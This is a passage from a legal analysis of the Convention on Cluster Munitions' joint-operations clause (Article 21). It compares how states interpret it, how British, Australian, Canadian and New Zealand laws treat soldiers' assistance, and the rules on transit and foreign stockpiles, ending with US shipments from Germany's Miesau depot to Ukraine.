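The Coalition's general rule is narrower than what some of its members argue for. The Coalition told the parties that they must not "intentionally or deliberately" assist, encourage or induce prohibited acts. Human Rights Watch, a Coalition member, prefers the wider "proximately contributes" test, which could also cover unintended help. The Coalition's rule is closer to Ireland's position and more likely to win over governments that worry about their soldiers.

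### How many states take each side

In 2011, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor counted at least 17 parties and signatories that broadly supported the restrictive reading. It classed eight as ambiguous: Belgium, France, Montenegro, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom openly disagreed with the restrictive reading.

The number of states that the campaign counts as taking the restrictive view has since grown to at least 38. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom take the permissive view. France, the Netherlands and Spain are in between. They accept that Article 21 allows joint operations but have not made clear which forms of help it permits.

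States in the restrictive group hold very different positions. Mexico and Malawi ruled out deliberate assistance. Guatemala went much further and said in 2009 that it would not join any military operation with states that use cluster munitions, a refusal the convention does not require. Bosnia and Herzegovina's foreign ministry gave a restrictive answer but warned that its defence ministry might disagree. Bulgaria called the list in paragraph 4 exhaustive, as permissive states do, but also said that joint operations do not authorise acts banned by the convention.

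The evidence on the permissive side also varies. Britain said its troops could not request cluster munitions when they had exclusive control over the choice of munitions, but "could facilitate operations" in which a partner might use them. Australia said the ban on assistance "is subject to the exception contained in Article 21". Japan was reluctant to discuss the question publicly, and the Monitor's 2011 account of its position relied on the leaked American cable.

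The Coalition told the 2024 meeting that a majority of parties and signatories appeared to agree with it, judging by their statements and actions. Public statements alone do not show a majority, because the 38 states that have publicly agreed are fewer than a third of the 124 parties and signatories. About 80 have no recorded position, and many of those have no foreign troops to work with and little reason to examine the question.

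The count does not settle the legal dispute either. Under Article 31, later practice shapes a treaty's meaning only if it establishes agreement among the parties, and four of them openly or privately reject the majority view. All four were among the six signatories that a Human Rights Watch release, republished by Common Dreams (2009), named as the most worried about joint operations: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. A growing restrictive majority puts political pressure on the four, but it cannot bind them to an interpretation they have consistently rejected.

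### The House of Lords in June 2025

The British government defended its position in Parliament on 9 June 2025. Lord Godson asked whether ministers were too confident that Article 21 would withstand a legal challenge, given what he called "Russian lawfare" (Hansard, *Cluster Munitions Convention*, 2025). He cited the 2010 study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, which concluded that the assistance ban applies at all times, and asked whether the government was certain that this conclusion was wrong.

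The minister replied that he was satisfied. He said that British law clearly set out the rules on military cooperation, that these rules had "functioned effectively" since 2010, and that British forces had fought alongside all their allies, both inside and outside the convention. Lord Browne suggested a simpler answer and read out paragraph 3, and the minister agreed with him.

Neither answer dealt with the study's main argument. A British statute can protect soldiers in British courts, but it cannot determine Britain's treaty obligations to other parties. Fifteen years without a legal challenge shows that the arrangement has been workable, but not that it is lawful. Paragraph 3 is the text that best supports the government, but Lord Browne quoted it without paragraph 2, and the dispute is about how to read the two together.

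Another peer then raised the duties in Article 21 and asked whether Britain had made formal representations to its closest allies outside the convention. "Absolutely; we are committed to it," the minister said. He then discussed mine clearance in Angola and support for Ukraine, adding "I am not making a judgment", but did not name any ally Britain had approached or say when. He later said that Britain discourages all states from acquiring and using cluster munitions, whether or not they are parties.

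### Condemning use at the review conferences

The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and their duty under paragraph 2 to discourage the use of cluster munitions affects what they can say there about use by their allies. The paragraph does not require a party to condemn an ally publicly, but condemnation is an obvious way to discourage use.

The First Review Conference, in Dubrovnik in 2015, adopted the sentence "We condemn any use of cluster munitions by any actor". Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2016* (2016) reports that Croatia and its partners, including the campaign, had worked for weeks to prevent others from weakening the declaration, and that the sentence passed unamended.

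The Lao foreign minister, Thongsavanh Phomvihane, chaired the Third Review Conference in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026 (Xinhua, *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos*, 2026). In July, the Lao presidency had circulated a draft declaration, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). It condemned the use of cluster munitions "by any actor, under any circumstances" and called on all states to stop using, making, storing and transferring them.

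The condemnation in the draft began with "Guided by the object and provisions of the Convention", which the 2015 sentence did not contain. Those provisions include Article 21, so a government that holds the permissive reading could endorse the condemnation without accepting that its own help to an ally was unlawful. The draft also cited the assistance ban but did not mention joint operations.

The conference's outcome appears to have followed the draft closely. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) quotes a Cambodian official, Heng Ratana, as saying the conference strongly condemned any use by any party under any circumstances. He had an interest in stressing this because Cambodia accuses Thailand of firing millions of submunitions into its territory.

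Governments also agreed on a new five-year programme, the Vientiane Capital Action Plan, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). The July version, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026), would have turned parts of Article 21 into tasks that parties could report on. Parties would condemn documented use by anyone, raise concerns about alleged use, and hold talks with states that still rely on the weapon, including "at regional, political and military levels". The draft would also track how many parties report notifying non-parties of their obligations.

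The draft plan included a request that parties discourage the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions "in every possible way", whereas paragraph 2 of Article 21 requires best efforts to discourage only their use. The plan was not legally binding by its own terms, so a party that ignored the wider request would not breach the convention, though it might have to explain why at the next meeting.

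No party appears to have used the convention's formal procedures in recent years to challenge either reading. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) stated, in a bracketed passage still open to change, that nobody had raised a formal compliance concern under Article 8 during the review period. It also mentioned unverified reports of cluster munition use on the territory of parties.

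Mali, which opposed Article 21 during the negotiations, is one of the parties facing such allegations. Mine Action Review considers it possible that Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports the Malian army, supplied the munitions. If Mali acquired or used them, Article 21 would be no defence on either reading, because paragraph 4 excludes both acts.

Mali's responsibility would be harder to determine if Africa Corps personnel had fired the munitions themselves. Mine Action Review argues that Mali is responsible for foreign forces it contracts, even when they come from a state outside the convention. Mali might answer that it was only cooperating with Russia, as paragraph 3 allows. That argument would fail if the force was acting on Mali's behalf, because its use of the munitions would count as Mali's own. If the force was acting for Russia, Mali would be responsible only for any help it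 gave, and the outcome could depend on which reading of Article 21 is correct.

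## What soldiers may do in joint operations under national law

The Convention on Cluster Munitions binds states, so a soldier can be imprisoned for breaching its bans only under national law. Article 9 requires each party to back the bans with criminal penalties, so legislators had to decide what Article 21 means for a pilot, a staff officer or a truck driver. The maximum sentence for unlawfully helping someone to use cluster munitions is 14 years in the United Kingdom, 10 in Australia, 7 in New Zealand and 5 in Canada.

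Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all work closely with American forces, and each has a law with a provision on joint operations. New Zealand's provision follows the restrictive reading of Article 21, and the other three follow the permissive one. Military orders sometimes forbid acts that the statute allows. Soldiers must obey those orders, but a defence ministry can change them without a vote in parliament.

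### Britain: a defence for deliberate help

The UK's *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010* makes it an offence to use, make, acquire, possess or transfer cluster munitions, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. Section 9 gives a defence to people who commit some of these offences during a joint operation or other defence cooperation. The defence applies only if at least one of the other states is not a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the operation involves, or "might involve", conduct the convention forbids to its parties. Almost any campaign alongside the United States would meet these conditions.

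The defence covers the offences that the UK Parliament listed in a schedule to the Act. These include possessing cluster munitions and helping someone else to use, possess or transfer them. The defence does not cover using, producing, acquiring or transferring the munitions, or helping someone else to produce or acquire them.

For the tanker crew that knowingly refuels a bomber carrying cluster munitions, the Act works as follows:

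1. The crew has assisted another person to use the weapon, which is an offence under section 2.
2. Section 9 offers a defence, because the crew acted in an operation with a non-party.
3. The crew must point to some evidence that only the non-party's forces would drop the bombs, or that it had good reason to think so.
4. The court must then accept the defence unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt.

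In England and Wales, a case cannot begin without the Attorney General's consent. The Act makes people in the Crown's service criminally liable, but not the Crown itself.

During the negotiations, governments said that soldiers who helped by accident needed protection. British soldiers already have this protection under section 7, which gives a defence to anyone who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that cluster munitions might be involved. In practice, section 9 therefore protects people who knew, or had reason to suspect, what they were helping with.

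The Act also leaves out Article 21's rule on express requests. The government's explanatory notes to the *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act* (2010) quote this rule but do not list requests among the offences that the defence does not cover. As worded, the Act would protect a British officer who asked American gunners for cluster shells, even if the choice of shells was entirely British. A court might avoid that result by treating an officer with so much control as the user of the weapon.

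Military orders specify what national law leaves open. UnHerd (2023), a British online magazine, quotes a directive from the Chief of the Defence Staff, disclosed in 2021 through a freedom of information request. British personnel may not "expressly request, or direct" the use of cluster munitions, or crew an aircraft or weapons platform that dispenses them. They may refuel and service allied aircraft, handle and transport materiel that may include cluster munitions, and train allied soldiers to use them. According to UnHerd, they may also call for fire support that they know will use cluster munitions. The article concludes that British forces can do almost anything short of firing the weapon, but this understates the ban on requests.

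British negotiators had described Article 21 more narrowly. At the Dublin conference, Venezuela warned that a provision on joint operations would create two classes of member. Britain replied that paragraph 4 should prevent parties from using the provision as an exception to Article 1, according to *Interoperability*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report. Two years later, British law made such an exception for assistance.

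### Australia: "So yes—it can"

The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Cluster Munitions Prohibition) Act 2012* (2012) added Australia's rules to the national Criminal Code. Under section 72.38, a person who assists, encourages or induces someone else to do a prohibited act commits an offence only if the other person does it and the helper intended it. The treaty does not specify whether either condition is required.

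Section 72.41 provides a defence for Australian citizens, military personnel and government contractors who act during military cooperation with a state outside the treaty. The defence does not cover acts connected with Australia itself using, making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, or express requests for the weapon where Australia alone controls the choice. Because accidental help is not an offence, the defence, as in Britain, matters mainly to people who meant their ally to use the weapon.

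When the committee's chair asked whether Australian troops could help an ally use, develop or stockpile cluster munitions, Greg Manning of the Attorney-General's Department replied, "So yes—it can." The government said Australians could serve in combined headquarters, take part in planning and provide logistical support. Ground troops could also receive close air support "even when cluster munitions might be used".

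Under the Department of Defence's own limits, personnel would not physically fire or release the weapon, and they "should not be the first or the last in the chain of command" when an ally used it. An Australian at an intermediate headquarters could therefore pass on a strike order but not originate it or carry it out. The limit on firing or releasing the weapon matters for a pilot on exchange with an American squadron, because the statute excludes acts connected with "the Commonwealth" (the Australian state) using the weapon, and a lawyer could argue that a bomb dropped on American orders is an American use.

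Most of those who gave evidence opposed the defence. The Red Cross warned that it could permit Australians to train and plan for the use of cluster munitions. Several groups wanted the bill to protect only "mere participation" and unintended or remote help. The Law Council of Australia suggested instead that the government and the armed forces report regularly to the committee on how they were complying, which would have exposed military orders to outside scrutiny. The committee was satisfied with the bill, and section 72.41 became law in the wording its critics had opposed.

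The government also explained why it could not simply copy its approach to landmines. An army usually plans a minefield in advance, so an officer from a state party can decline to take part in the decision, whereas an aircraft or a gun battery may use cluster munitions within minutes of a call for help. This is a good reason to give legal protection to troops under fire, but a weak reason to extend it to staff who have days to plan a strike.

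### The fight over clause 11 in Canada

Canada's first bill, S-10, began in the Senate, where the government argued before the Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade that clause 11 would keep Canadian forces "fully interoperable" with the American military and preserve exchange posts. Walter Natynczyk, a former defence chief, told a House of Commons committee that he spent 2004 on exchange with the US Army as a deputy commanding general of the multinational force in Iraq. An officer at that level may have to approve operations in which American aircraft drop American munitions.

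The bill that followed, C-6, met strong opposition in late 2013. As drafted, clause 11 would have let Canadians on exchange with an ally use cluster munitions themselves. One witness, quoted by openparliament.ca, said the clause went "well beyond the text of the convention" and cited an open letter from 26 Canadian scholars.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Development* (2013) debated four main changes to the clause on 10 December:

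- **Liberal amendment.** Marc Garneau wanted to forbid "active assistance", defined as intending to help another person in a prohibited activity while knowing that the person was engaged in it. The committee voted it down.
- **Green amendment.** Elizabeth May proposed allowing participation in joint operations that did not amount to "active assistance". She and Garneau both drew on Canada's approach to landmines. Her amendment also failed.
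- **New Democratic amendment.** Paul Dewar wanted to replace the exceptions with the list of forbidden acts in Article 21(4). His text did not become law either.
- **Government amendment.** David Anderson proposed deleting the word "using" from the exception for exchange personnel. The House of Commons of Canada recorded a vote of 11 to 0 in favour.

The defeat of Garneau's Liberal amendment is the most revealing. The amendment would have protected soldiers who helped unknowingly, which ministers had said was the aim of the clause. The government members preferred an exception that also covers soldiers who know what they are helping with.

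Dewar's amendment was less strict than it sounded, because copying the treaty's list would also have copied the dispute over whether that list is complete. The legality of planning a strike or refuelling a bomber would have remained uncertain, but the amendment would have removed the express permission to authorise an ally's use of the weapon. Sabine Nolke, a foreign ministry official, objected that Article 21(4) restricts states, whereas the bill dealt with the criminal liability of individuals. Australia had already avoided that difficulty with a law that applies to individuals but whose test is whether the choice of munition was within the state's exclusive control.

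Colonel Chris Penny, a military lawyer, made a better case for the exception on requests. A Canadian controller on the ground may call for air support without naming a munition. When the aircraft arrives, the pilot may say what it is carrying and ask the controller to authorise the drop. A controller who does so has arguably made an express request for cluster munitions, although the ally chose them when it armed the aircraft. Artillery raises the same problem, because a soldier who sees the first shell burst and sends corrected coordinates knows what type of shell will come next.

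Penny's example justifies some protection for a controller whose unit is under attack and who has no other aircraft to call. It is a much weaker argument for exempting a general at headquarters who has time to ask for a different weapon.

The Parliament of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) received assent on 6 November 2014. In the version current in June 2026, section 11 still protects people who do any of the following while cooperating with a non-party:

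- direct or authorise an activity that may involve the ally's use of cluster munitions
- expressly request the weapon, if the choice is not within the exclusive control of the Canadian Forces
- acquire or possess the weapon while on exchange with the ally's forces
- transport the ally's cluster munitions
- aid, abet or counsel a prohibited act that is not an offence for the person who commits it

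Only military personnel and certain public employees can rely on the first three exceptions, but anyone can rely on the last two. The exception for aiding is very broad, because it covers help with developing and making the weapon as well as using it. A Canadian engineer on a joint military project could apparently help an ally design a cluster munition, but the British defence would not cover such help.

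In the final debates in June 2014, the Canadian government argued that other countries had clauses similar to its own. Lois Brown, a parliamentary secretary, read out New Zealand's provision, according to openparliament.ca's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014). New Zealand's law was a poor precedent for Canada's because it protects soldiers who "merely" take part in joint operations and has no exception for authorising strikes or carrying cluster munitions.

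Canadian military directives allow less than the Act does. According to March 2023 testimony on openparliament.ca, they bar Canadian personnel from using cluster munitions even while on exchange, carrying them on Canadian military vehicles, or training others to use them. The testimony mentions no restriction on a Canadian commander authorising an ally's strike with cluster munitions.

An official said the limit on transport was in a directive and not in the Act because the directive applies only to Canadian soldiers. A criminal ban would apply to anyone on Canadian territory, including foreign crews on overflights and port visits, according to openparliament.ca. This explanation is unconvincing, because Parliament could have written an offence for Canadian soldiers alone. It had already made the first three exceptions in section 11 depend on a person's status.

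Earl Turcotte, Canada's chief negotiator, who had resigned over the government's plans, was still asking for an amendment in 2023, when the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. He called Canada the only country with such exceptions in its law (Turcotte 2023). British and Australian law also protect assistance in general, so he was wrong on that point. His claim is closer to the truth about commanders, because neither country's law expressly permits an officer to direct or authorise an ally's use of the weapon.

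### New Zealand and Norway

New Zealand's *Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act 2009* forbids a person to assist, encourage or induce prohibited acts "in any way", restoring three words that the convention's negotiators dropped. Under its short exception for joint operations, soldiers do not break the law "merely by engaging" in military activities with a state outside the convention that is able to do what the Act forbids.

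The exception in New Zealand law covers soldiers who "merely" take part in a joint operation. A New Zealand officer may serve in a coalition headquarters while an American squadron elsewhere drops cluster munitions. If the officer helps to plan one of those strikes, that is more than taking part in the operation, and the ban on assistance applies.

New Zealand has a separate offence for soldiers who expressly request cluster munitions when its forces have exclusive control over the choice. This offence seems unnecessary, because a request already counts as encouragement. It gives a defence lawyer only a weak argument that Parliament meant to allow all other requests, since the general ban contains no such exception and asking for a weapon by name is not "merely" taking part. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *New Zealand* profile describes the ban on assistance as "without qualification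 or limitation".

In Dublin, New Zealand had supported including an article on joint operations, so its strict law did not come from opposition to Article 21. It later offered other states a model law based on its approach, in a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2011) working paper. The "merely by engaging" clause is an optional addition in the model for states that have armed forces.

Norway, a NATO member, also took a restrictive view. Human Rights Watch reports that an explanatory annex to Norway's implementing law says parties may not rely on the provision for military cooperation to do anything the convention forbids. The annex states a clear principle but does not list particular acts, so it gives Norwegian officers less practical guidance than British officers have.

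Other states' laws ban assistance without mentioning joint operations. Human Rights Watch (2015) infers that these states' forces may not help with prohibited acts during such operations. This is the natural reading, although a court could still use Article 21 to interpret these laws. A strict ban is also little burden for some of these states. Samoa, for example, bans direct and indirect assistance but has no army.

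### Seven acts in four countries

The table assumes that the ally is not a party to the convention and that the soldier knows cluster munitions will be involved. "Allowed" means only that national criminal law gives the soldier a defence or exception. The state may still be breaching the convention.

| Act | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving on exchange in a unit that has the weapon | Allowed, but not using it; orders also bar joining the crew that fires it | Allowed; the defence department bars firing it | Allowed, including possessing it, but not using it | Allowed, but not possessing it or helping with its use |
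| Planning a strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Offence |
| Refuelling the bomber | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Offence |
| Transporting the munitions | Allowed, except into or out of the UK | Probably allowed | Allowed; orders bar the use of Canadian military vehicles | Offence |
| Authorising the ally's strike | Apparently allowed by the Act; orders bar directing one | Probably allowed if Australia lacks exclusive control of the choice | Allowed | Offence |
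| Calling for fire support without naming a munition | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Requesting the munition by name | Apparently allowed by the Act; barred by orders | Allowed if Australia lacks exclusive control of the choice | Allowed if Canada lacks exclusive control of the choice | Offence |

The entries in the New Zealand column depend on the meaning of "merely", which the Act does not define. Fire support is the hardest entry to decide. Calling for help under attack is an ordinary part of an operation, but if the only aircraft overhead carries cluster munitions, the call also leads directly to their use. Prosecutors would have good reason not to pursue such a case, and New Zealand's Attorney-General would have to consent to any charge.

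### German troops in Lithuania

These laws were mostly written with an American ally on a distant battlefield in mind. Lithuania is a different case, because the non-party is the host. Germany, which remains a party to both the cluster munitions convention and the Ottawa convention, is stationing a brigade there. Lithuania has left both conventions, and its defence minister said the country was prepared to use "absolutely everything" to defend itself.

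Suppose Lithuania lays anti-personnel mines along part of its border and fires cluster shells at an advancing force. Both acts would be lawful for Lithuania if it followed the general rules on protecting civilians. The table shows what Germany's treaty duties would allow German troops to do. The last column uses Ireland's approach to Article 21, which exempts only unintended or remote help.

| Act by German troops | Mines, under the Ottawa convention | Cluster munitions, permissive reading | Cluster munitions, Ireland's approach |
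|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting beside Lithuanian units | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Laying or firing the weapon on Lithuanian orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Helping to plan its use | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Carrying it to the front | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Training Lithuanians to use it | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Asking Lithuania to use it | Forbidden | Allowed unless Germany has exclusive control of the choice | Forbidden |
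| Benefiting from its use without having helped | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |

The permissive reading has the odd result that a German driver could deliver cluster shells to a Lithuanian battery but not mines to the engineers next to it. Ireland's approach treats the two deliveries alike, which makes it easier to teach to soldiers.

The Ottawa convention would cause more trouble for the brigade's commanders than for its drivers. Agule and colleagues list Germany among the NATO members that said they would reject orders to use mines and rules of engagement that permit them. But Lithuania's plan for defending its territory may include minefields. Lithuanian officers could plan the minefields separately and give German units maps of them, since receiving a map in order to avoid mines does not help anyone lay them.

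Artillery fire is harder to separate from mine-laying. In Ukraine, both armies lay mines in patterns that funnel attackers into areas where the defenders can fire on them, according to *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Verdirame, Grant and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the British think tank Policy Exchange. If German gunners only fire on enemy troops who have stopped at an existing Lithuanian minefield, they have not assisted in laying mines. But if German officers agree beforehand to cover a planned minefield with their guns, they have helped to design it and given Lithuania a reason to lay it, which is probably assistance and arguably also encouragement.

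The cluster convention is more demanding than the Ottawa convention in one respect. Article 21(2) requires Germany to try to discourage Lithuania from using cluster munitions, even on the permissive reading and even while German troops depend on Lithuanian artillery.

### Canadian troops in Latvia and British troops in Estonia

Canada leads NATO's multinational brigade in Latvia, and Britain leads the alliance's battlegroup in Estonia. Neither host now belongs to either convention.

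A Canadian commander in Latvia would face different rules for cluster munitions and mines. Section 11 protects a commander who authorises an operation in which Latvian forces may fire cluster munitions. Canada's 1998 instructions on mines, if they still apply, bar a force under Canadian command from using them, so the commander could not approve a minefield.

Verdirame and colleagues raise a similar problem for the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European militaries. They ask how Britain could command a multinational force using weapons that Britain considers illegal, and urge the government to reconsider its membership of both treaties. For cluster munitions, the 2010 Act already gives British officers a defence for helping with an ally's strike, although the directive bars them from directing it. The Landmines Act 1998 gives them a comparable defence in criminal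 law for mines, but the Ottawa convention has no joint-operations clause, so Britain would find it harder to justify such help under the treaty.

This difference helps explain why two British accounts seem to conflict. In a foreword to the Policy Exchange paper, the former defence secretary Ben Wallace wrote that the Ottawa convention, which has no joint-operations clause, had prevented Britain and others from helping Ukraine. In June 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that joining the cluster convention, which has such a clause, "does not constrain UK military capability nor prevent interoperability with allies", according to Hansard.

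In that debate, a peer asked whether the government had thoroughly analysed its legal obligations in view of a possible war, so that British troops would not walk into a "legal minefield". The minister said that Britain had developed alternative weapons and policies, but did not say whether anyone had carried out such an analysis. The exchange did not deal with anti-personnel mines laid by a host state.

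Britain's 2003 policy on mines ruled out both agreeing to plans that permit them and seeking direct military benefit from them. Applied literally, it would prevent the British battlegroup in Estonia from building its defence around minefields that Estonia lays on its own border.

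## Foreign stockpiles and transit

A party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions can help a non-party without sending troops, by letting it keep cluster munitions on the party's territory or move them across it. Weapons that a non-party owns and stores on a party's territory are a foreign stockpile. Transit means moving a non-party's weapons through a party's land, waters or airspace without a change of owner. The convention mentions neither practice. Its bans on transfer and stockpiling mostly don't cover them, so governments and campaigners argue about whether the ban on assistance does.

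### Why transit is not a transfer

Article 1 forbids parties to transfer cluster munitions "to anyone, directly or indirectly". Article 2 defines transfer more narrowly than ordinary English, in which a driver who takes shells from one country to another transfers them. Under Article 2, the munitions must move into or out of a country's territory, and somebody must also hand over both "title to and control over" them. The drafters took this definition from the Ottawa convention, whose drafters had taken it from a 1996 protocol on mines.

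If American soldiers drive cluster shells from a port in a state party to an American depot in the country next door, nobody has transferred anything under the convention's definition, because the United States owns and controls the shells throughout. Negotiators can write a definition that covers transit. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, for example, counts both transit and brokering as transfer.

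The assistance ban can still apply to transit, but only if the transit helps someone do something else that the convention forbids to its parties. Both that activity and the party's power to refuse transit vary from case to case.

| Movement | Prohibited activity the party might assist | Can the party refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| American trucks carry shells between two American depots | Stockpiling | Yes, unless a standing agreement already gives permission |
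| A loaded American bomber flies over on its way to a target | Use | Yes, because military aircraft need permission to enter foreign airspace |
| Trucks carry American shells to Ukraine | Transfer to Ukraine, and later use | Yes, unless a standing agreement already gives permission |
| An American ship carrying shells sails through an international strait | Stockpiling or use | No, because the law of the sea guarantees passage |

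Coastal states generally may not stop foreign ships, including warships, that pass peacefully through their territorial waters, and a state does not assist a voyage it has no right to prevent. The Cluster Munition Coalition's view that all transit through a party's "territory, airspace, or waters" is forbidden is therefore slightly too broad. This reasoning does not apply to port calls, because a state can refuse to let a ship into port.

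A government could object that the drafters deliberately left transit out of the definition of transfer, and that the assistance ban should not bring it back in. This objection has some force when an ally moves its own shells from one store to another, since movement alone is not prohibited, but much less when the shells are going to a new owner. The delivery to Ukraine is a transfer in the full sense because territory, title and control all change, and the transit country has helped to complete it.

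### Who stockpiles the weapons at a foreign base

Article 1 also forbids a party to stockpile cluster munitions. A host government that neither owns nor guards the shells in an ally's bunker can plausibly say that the ally is doing the stockpiling. The duty to destroy stocks raises a similar question, and the two conventions word that duty differently. Article 3 of the cluster convention covers munitions under a party's "jurisdiction and control", whereas Article 4 of the Ottawa convention covers mines that a party owns or possesses, or that are under its "jurisdiction or control".

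A foreign base remains part of the host country, so the host keeps at least some jurisdiction over it, while the foreign commander controls the depot. The host must destroy the mines in the depot, or make sure that someone does, if the duty covers mines under a state's "jurisdiction or control", but not if it covers only those under its "jurisdiction and control".

Hosts often answer by pointing to a status-of-forces agreement, a treaty that sets out the legal position of foreign troops. Such agreements typically let the visiting force run its own bases and give it the first right to prosecute its soldiers for acts on duty. They are good evidence that the visitor has control but poor evidence that the host has lost jurisdiction, because NATO's 1951 agreement also obliges visiting forces to respect the host country's law.

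Campaigners can also cite Article 9 of the cluster convention, which requires each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by persons "or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". Read literally, this includes stockpiling by foreign soldiers at a base on the party's territory, even if their own government never joined the convention. The drafters probably didn't expect a host such as Italy to arrest American soldiers, but a host can suppress a stockpile by asking its owner to remove it.

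Under Article 21(4), a party may not "itself stockpile or transfer" cluster munitions during military cooperation with a non-party. On the permissive reading, a host may let an ally store cluster munitions on its territory, because the host is not stockpiling them itself. On the restrictive reading, the ban on assistance still applies to the host. Ireland's approach, which exempts only unintended or remote help, is more useful. A government that leased land for a base decades ago and does not know what is in the bunkers has given remote help at most, but one that knows about the cluster munitions and renews the permission is deliberately helping its ally to stockpile them.

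The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a separate rule against letting another state station them on a party's territory. Defenders of foreign stockpiles could argue that this rule would be unnecessary if a ban on assistance already covered hosting. But treaty drafters often ban the same conduct twice as a precaution, and a later treaty with different parties is weak evidence of what governments agreed in Dublin in 2008.

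### How governments divide

The Cluster Munition Coalition counts at least 34 parties and signatories that have declared that the convention bans both transit and foreign stockpiles. Seven parties take the opposite view: Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. About 80 have no recorded position. Of the 23 NATO members that belong to the convention, ten are among the 34, five are among the seven, and eight are in neither group.

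A government's view of joint operations does not reliably predict its view of storage and transit.

| Parties | Does the assistance ban apply fully in joint operations? | Does the convention ban transit and foreign stockpiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Japan, United Kingdom | No | No |
| Netherlands | Unclear | No |
| Portugal, Sweden | Yes | No |
| France, Spain | Unclear | Yes |
| Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Norway | Yes | Yes |
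| Germany | Yes | No recorded position |

Portugal and Sweden hold that Article 21 does not excuse assistance, yet they would let an ally store cluster munitions on their soil. These positions seem inconsistent, but they are compatible if both states think that hosting and transit are not assistance. A government that lets a convoy pass gives only permission, unlike a Swedish officer who helps plan a strike. That distinction is hard to defend when the ally cannot make the journey without the permission.

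France and Spain reject transit and foreign stockpiles, although their view of Article 21 is unclear. Governments can state a rule about territory more easily than one about staff work, because they can name what they forbid without describing every task in a headquarters.

Section 72.42 of Australia's Criminal Code protects members of the armed forces of states outside the treaty who stockpile, retain or transfer cluster munitions in connection with their use of bases, ships or aircraft in Australia. It does not protect them if they use or make the weapons there. Because the section covers only foreign personnel, an Australian who guards or unloads the munitions needs the separate defence for military cooperation in section 72.41. Together, the two sections would allow the United States to keep a stockpile in Australia without anyone committing a crime.

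The Australian government said it would not approve such a stockpile. Its critics had wanted that promise in the statute. A later government could change the policy without asking Parliament.

### What the United States removed, and what it may have kept

Norway and Britain have confirmed that the United States removed its cluster munitions from their territory in 2010, the year the convention took effect. The removal from Britain shows that a close ally can ask for the weapons to go without losing its American bases. Britain may not have thought it had a legal duty to insist, since Britain and Norway disagree about whether the convention bans foreign stockpiles.

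The British request had possible exceptions, according to an American embassy cable from May 2009 that WikiLeaks later published. The cable describes talks in London about munitions on British territory, including Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a large American base. Existing stocks could stay until 2013. To bring in more after the convention bound Britain, the United States would need a temporary exception for a specific mission. The talks also covered munitions that crews might want to move from American ships at Diego Garcia onto aircraft there.

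According to the cable, a British official preferred to leave the exceptions unsettled until Parliament had completed ratification. That would let ministers tell members that they had asked the Americans to remove the weapons, without having to explain that there might be exceptions. The Foreign Office denied misleading Parliament. The cable gives only the American account and does not show that Britain ever granted an exception, but it is strong evidence that officials saw temporary storage as a way to keep the bases available for cluster munition missions.

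The Cluster Munition Coalition infers from the cables that the United States may still store cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Italy, Japan and Spain, all of which are parties to the treaty. Afghanistan no longer applies, because American forces left in August 2021. The evidence for the other three is more than 15 years old. Spain is one of the 34 states that consider foreign stockpiles forbidden, so any American stocks still there would contradict its own position.

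States hosting American mines had already faced the question under the Ottawa convention. Around 2000, campaigners estimated that the United States kept 123,000 anti-personnel mines in Norway, 115,000 in Japan, 112,000 in Germany, 11,000 in Qatar and 10,000 at Diego Garcia. Norway arranged for the mines to be removed before 1 March 2003, its own deadline for destroying stocks, and the last were gone by the end of 2002. Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain said the American mines were not under their jurisdiction or control.

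Norway's reading fits the Ottawa text better. The other four could reasonably say that they did not control the mines, but the convention also covers mines under a state's jurisdiction, and a host state keeps some jurisdiction over its territory when it signs a basing agreement.

### The depot at Miesau

Germany, like Norway, had a strong record of supporting the cluster convention. It was among the first 30 states to ratify, and in 2015 it finished destroying its own stockpile of 573,700 munitions, the largest any party has declared. It held the convention's presidency in 2017.

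In July 2023, President Joe Biden approved the first delivery of American cluster munitions to Ukraine. Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock said that Germany, as a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, "opposes sending cluster munitions to Ukraine". President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention as foreign minister in 2008, told the broadcaster ZDF that Germany should nevertheless not stand in the Americans' way. Neither said whether the shells would come from Germany.

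On 25 July 2024, *Panorama*, a programme on the German broadcaster ARD, reported that cluster munitions had travelled from the US Army's ammunition depot at Miesau, in Rhineland-Palatinate, across Germany and Poland to Ukraine, in shipments that began in July 2023. Human Rights Watch identifies them as two types of 155-millimetre artillery shell, the M864 and the M483A1.

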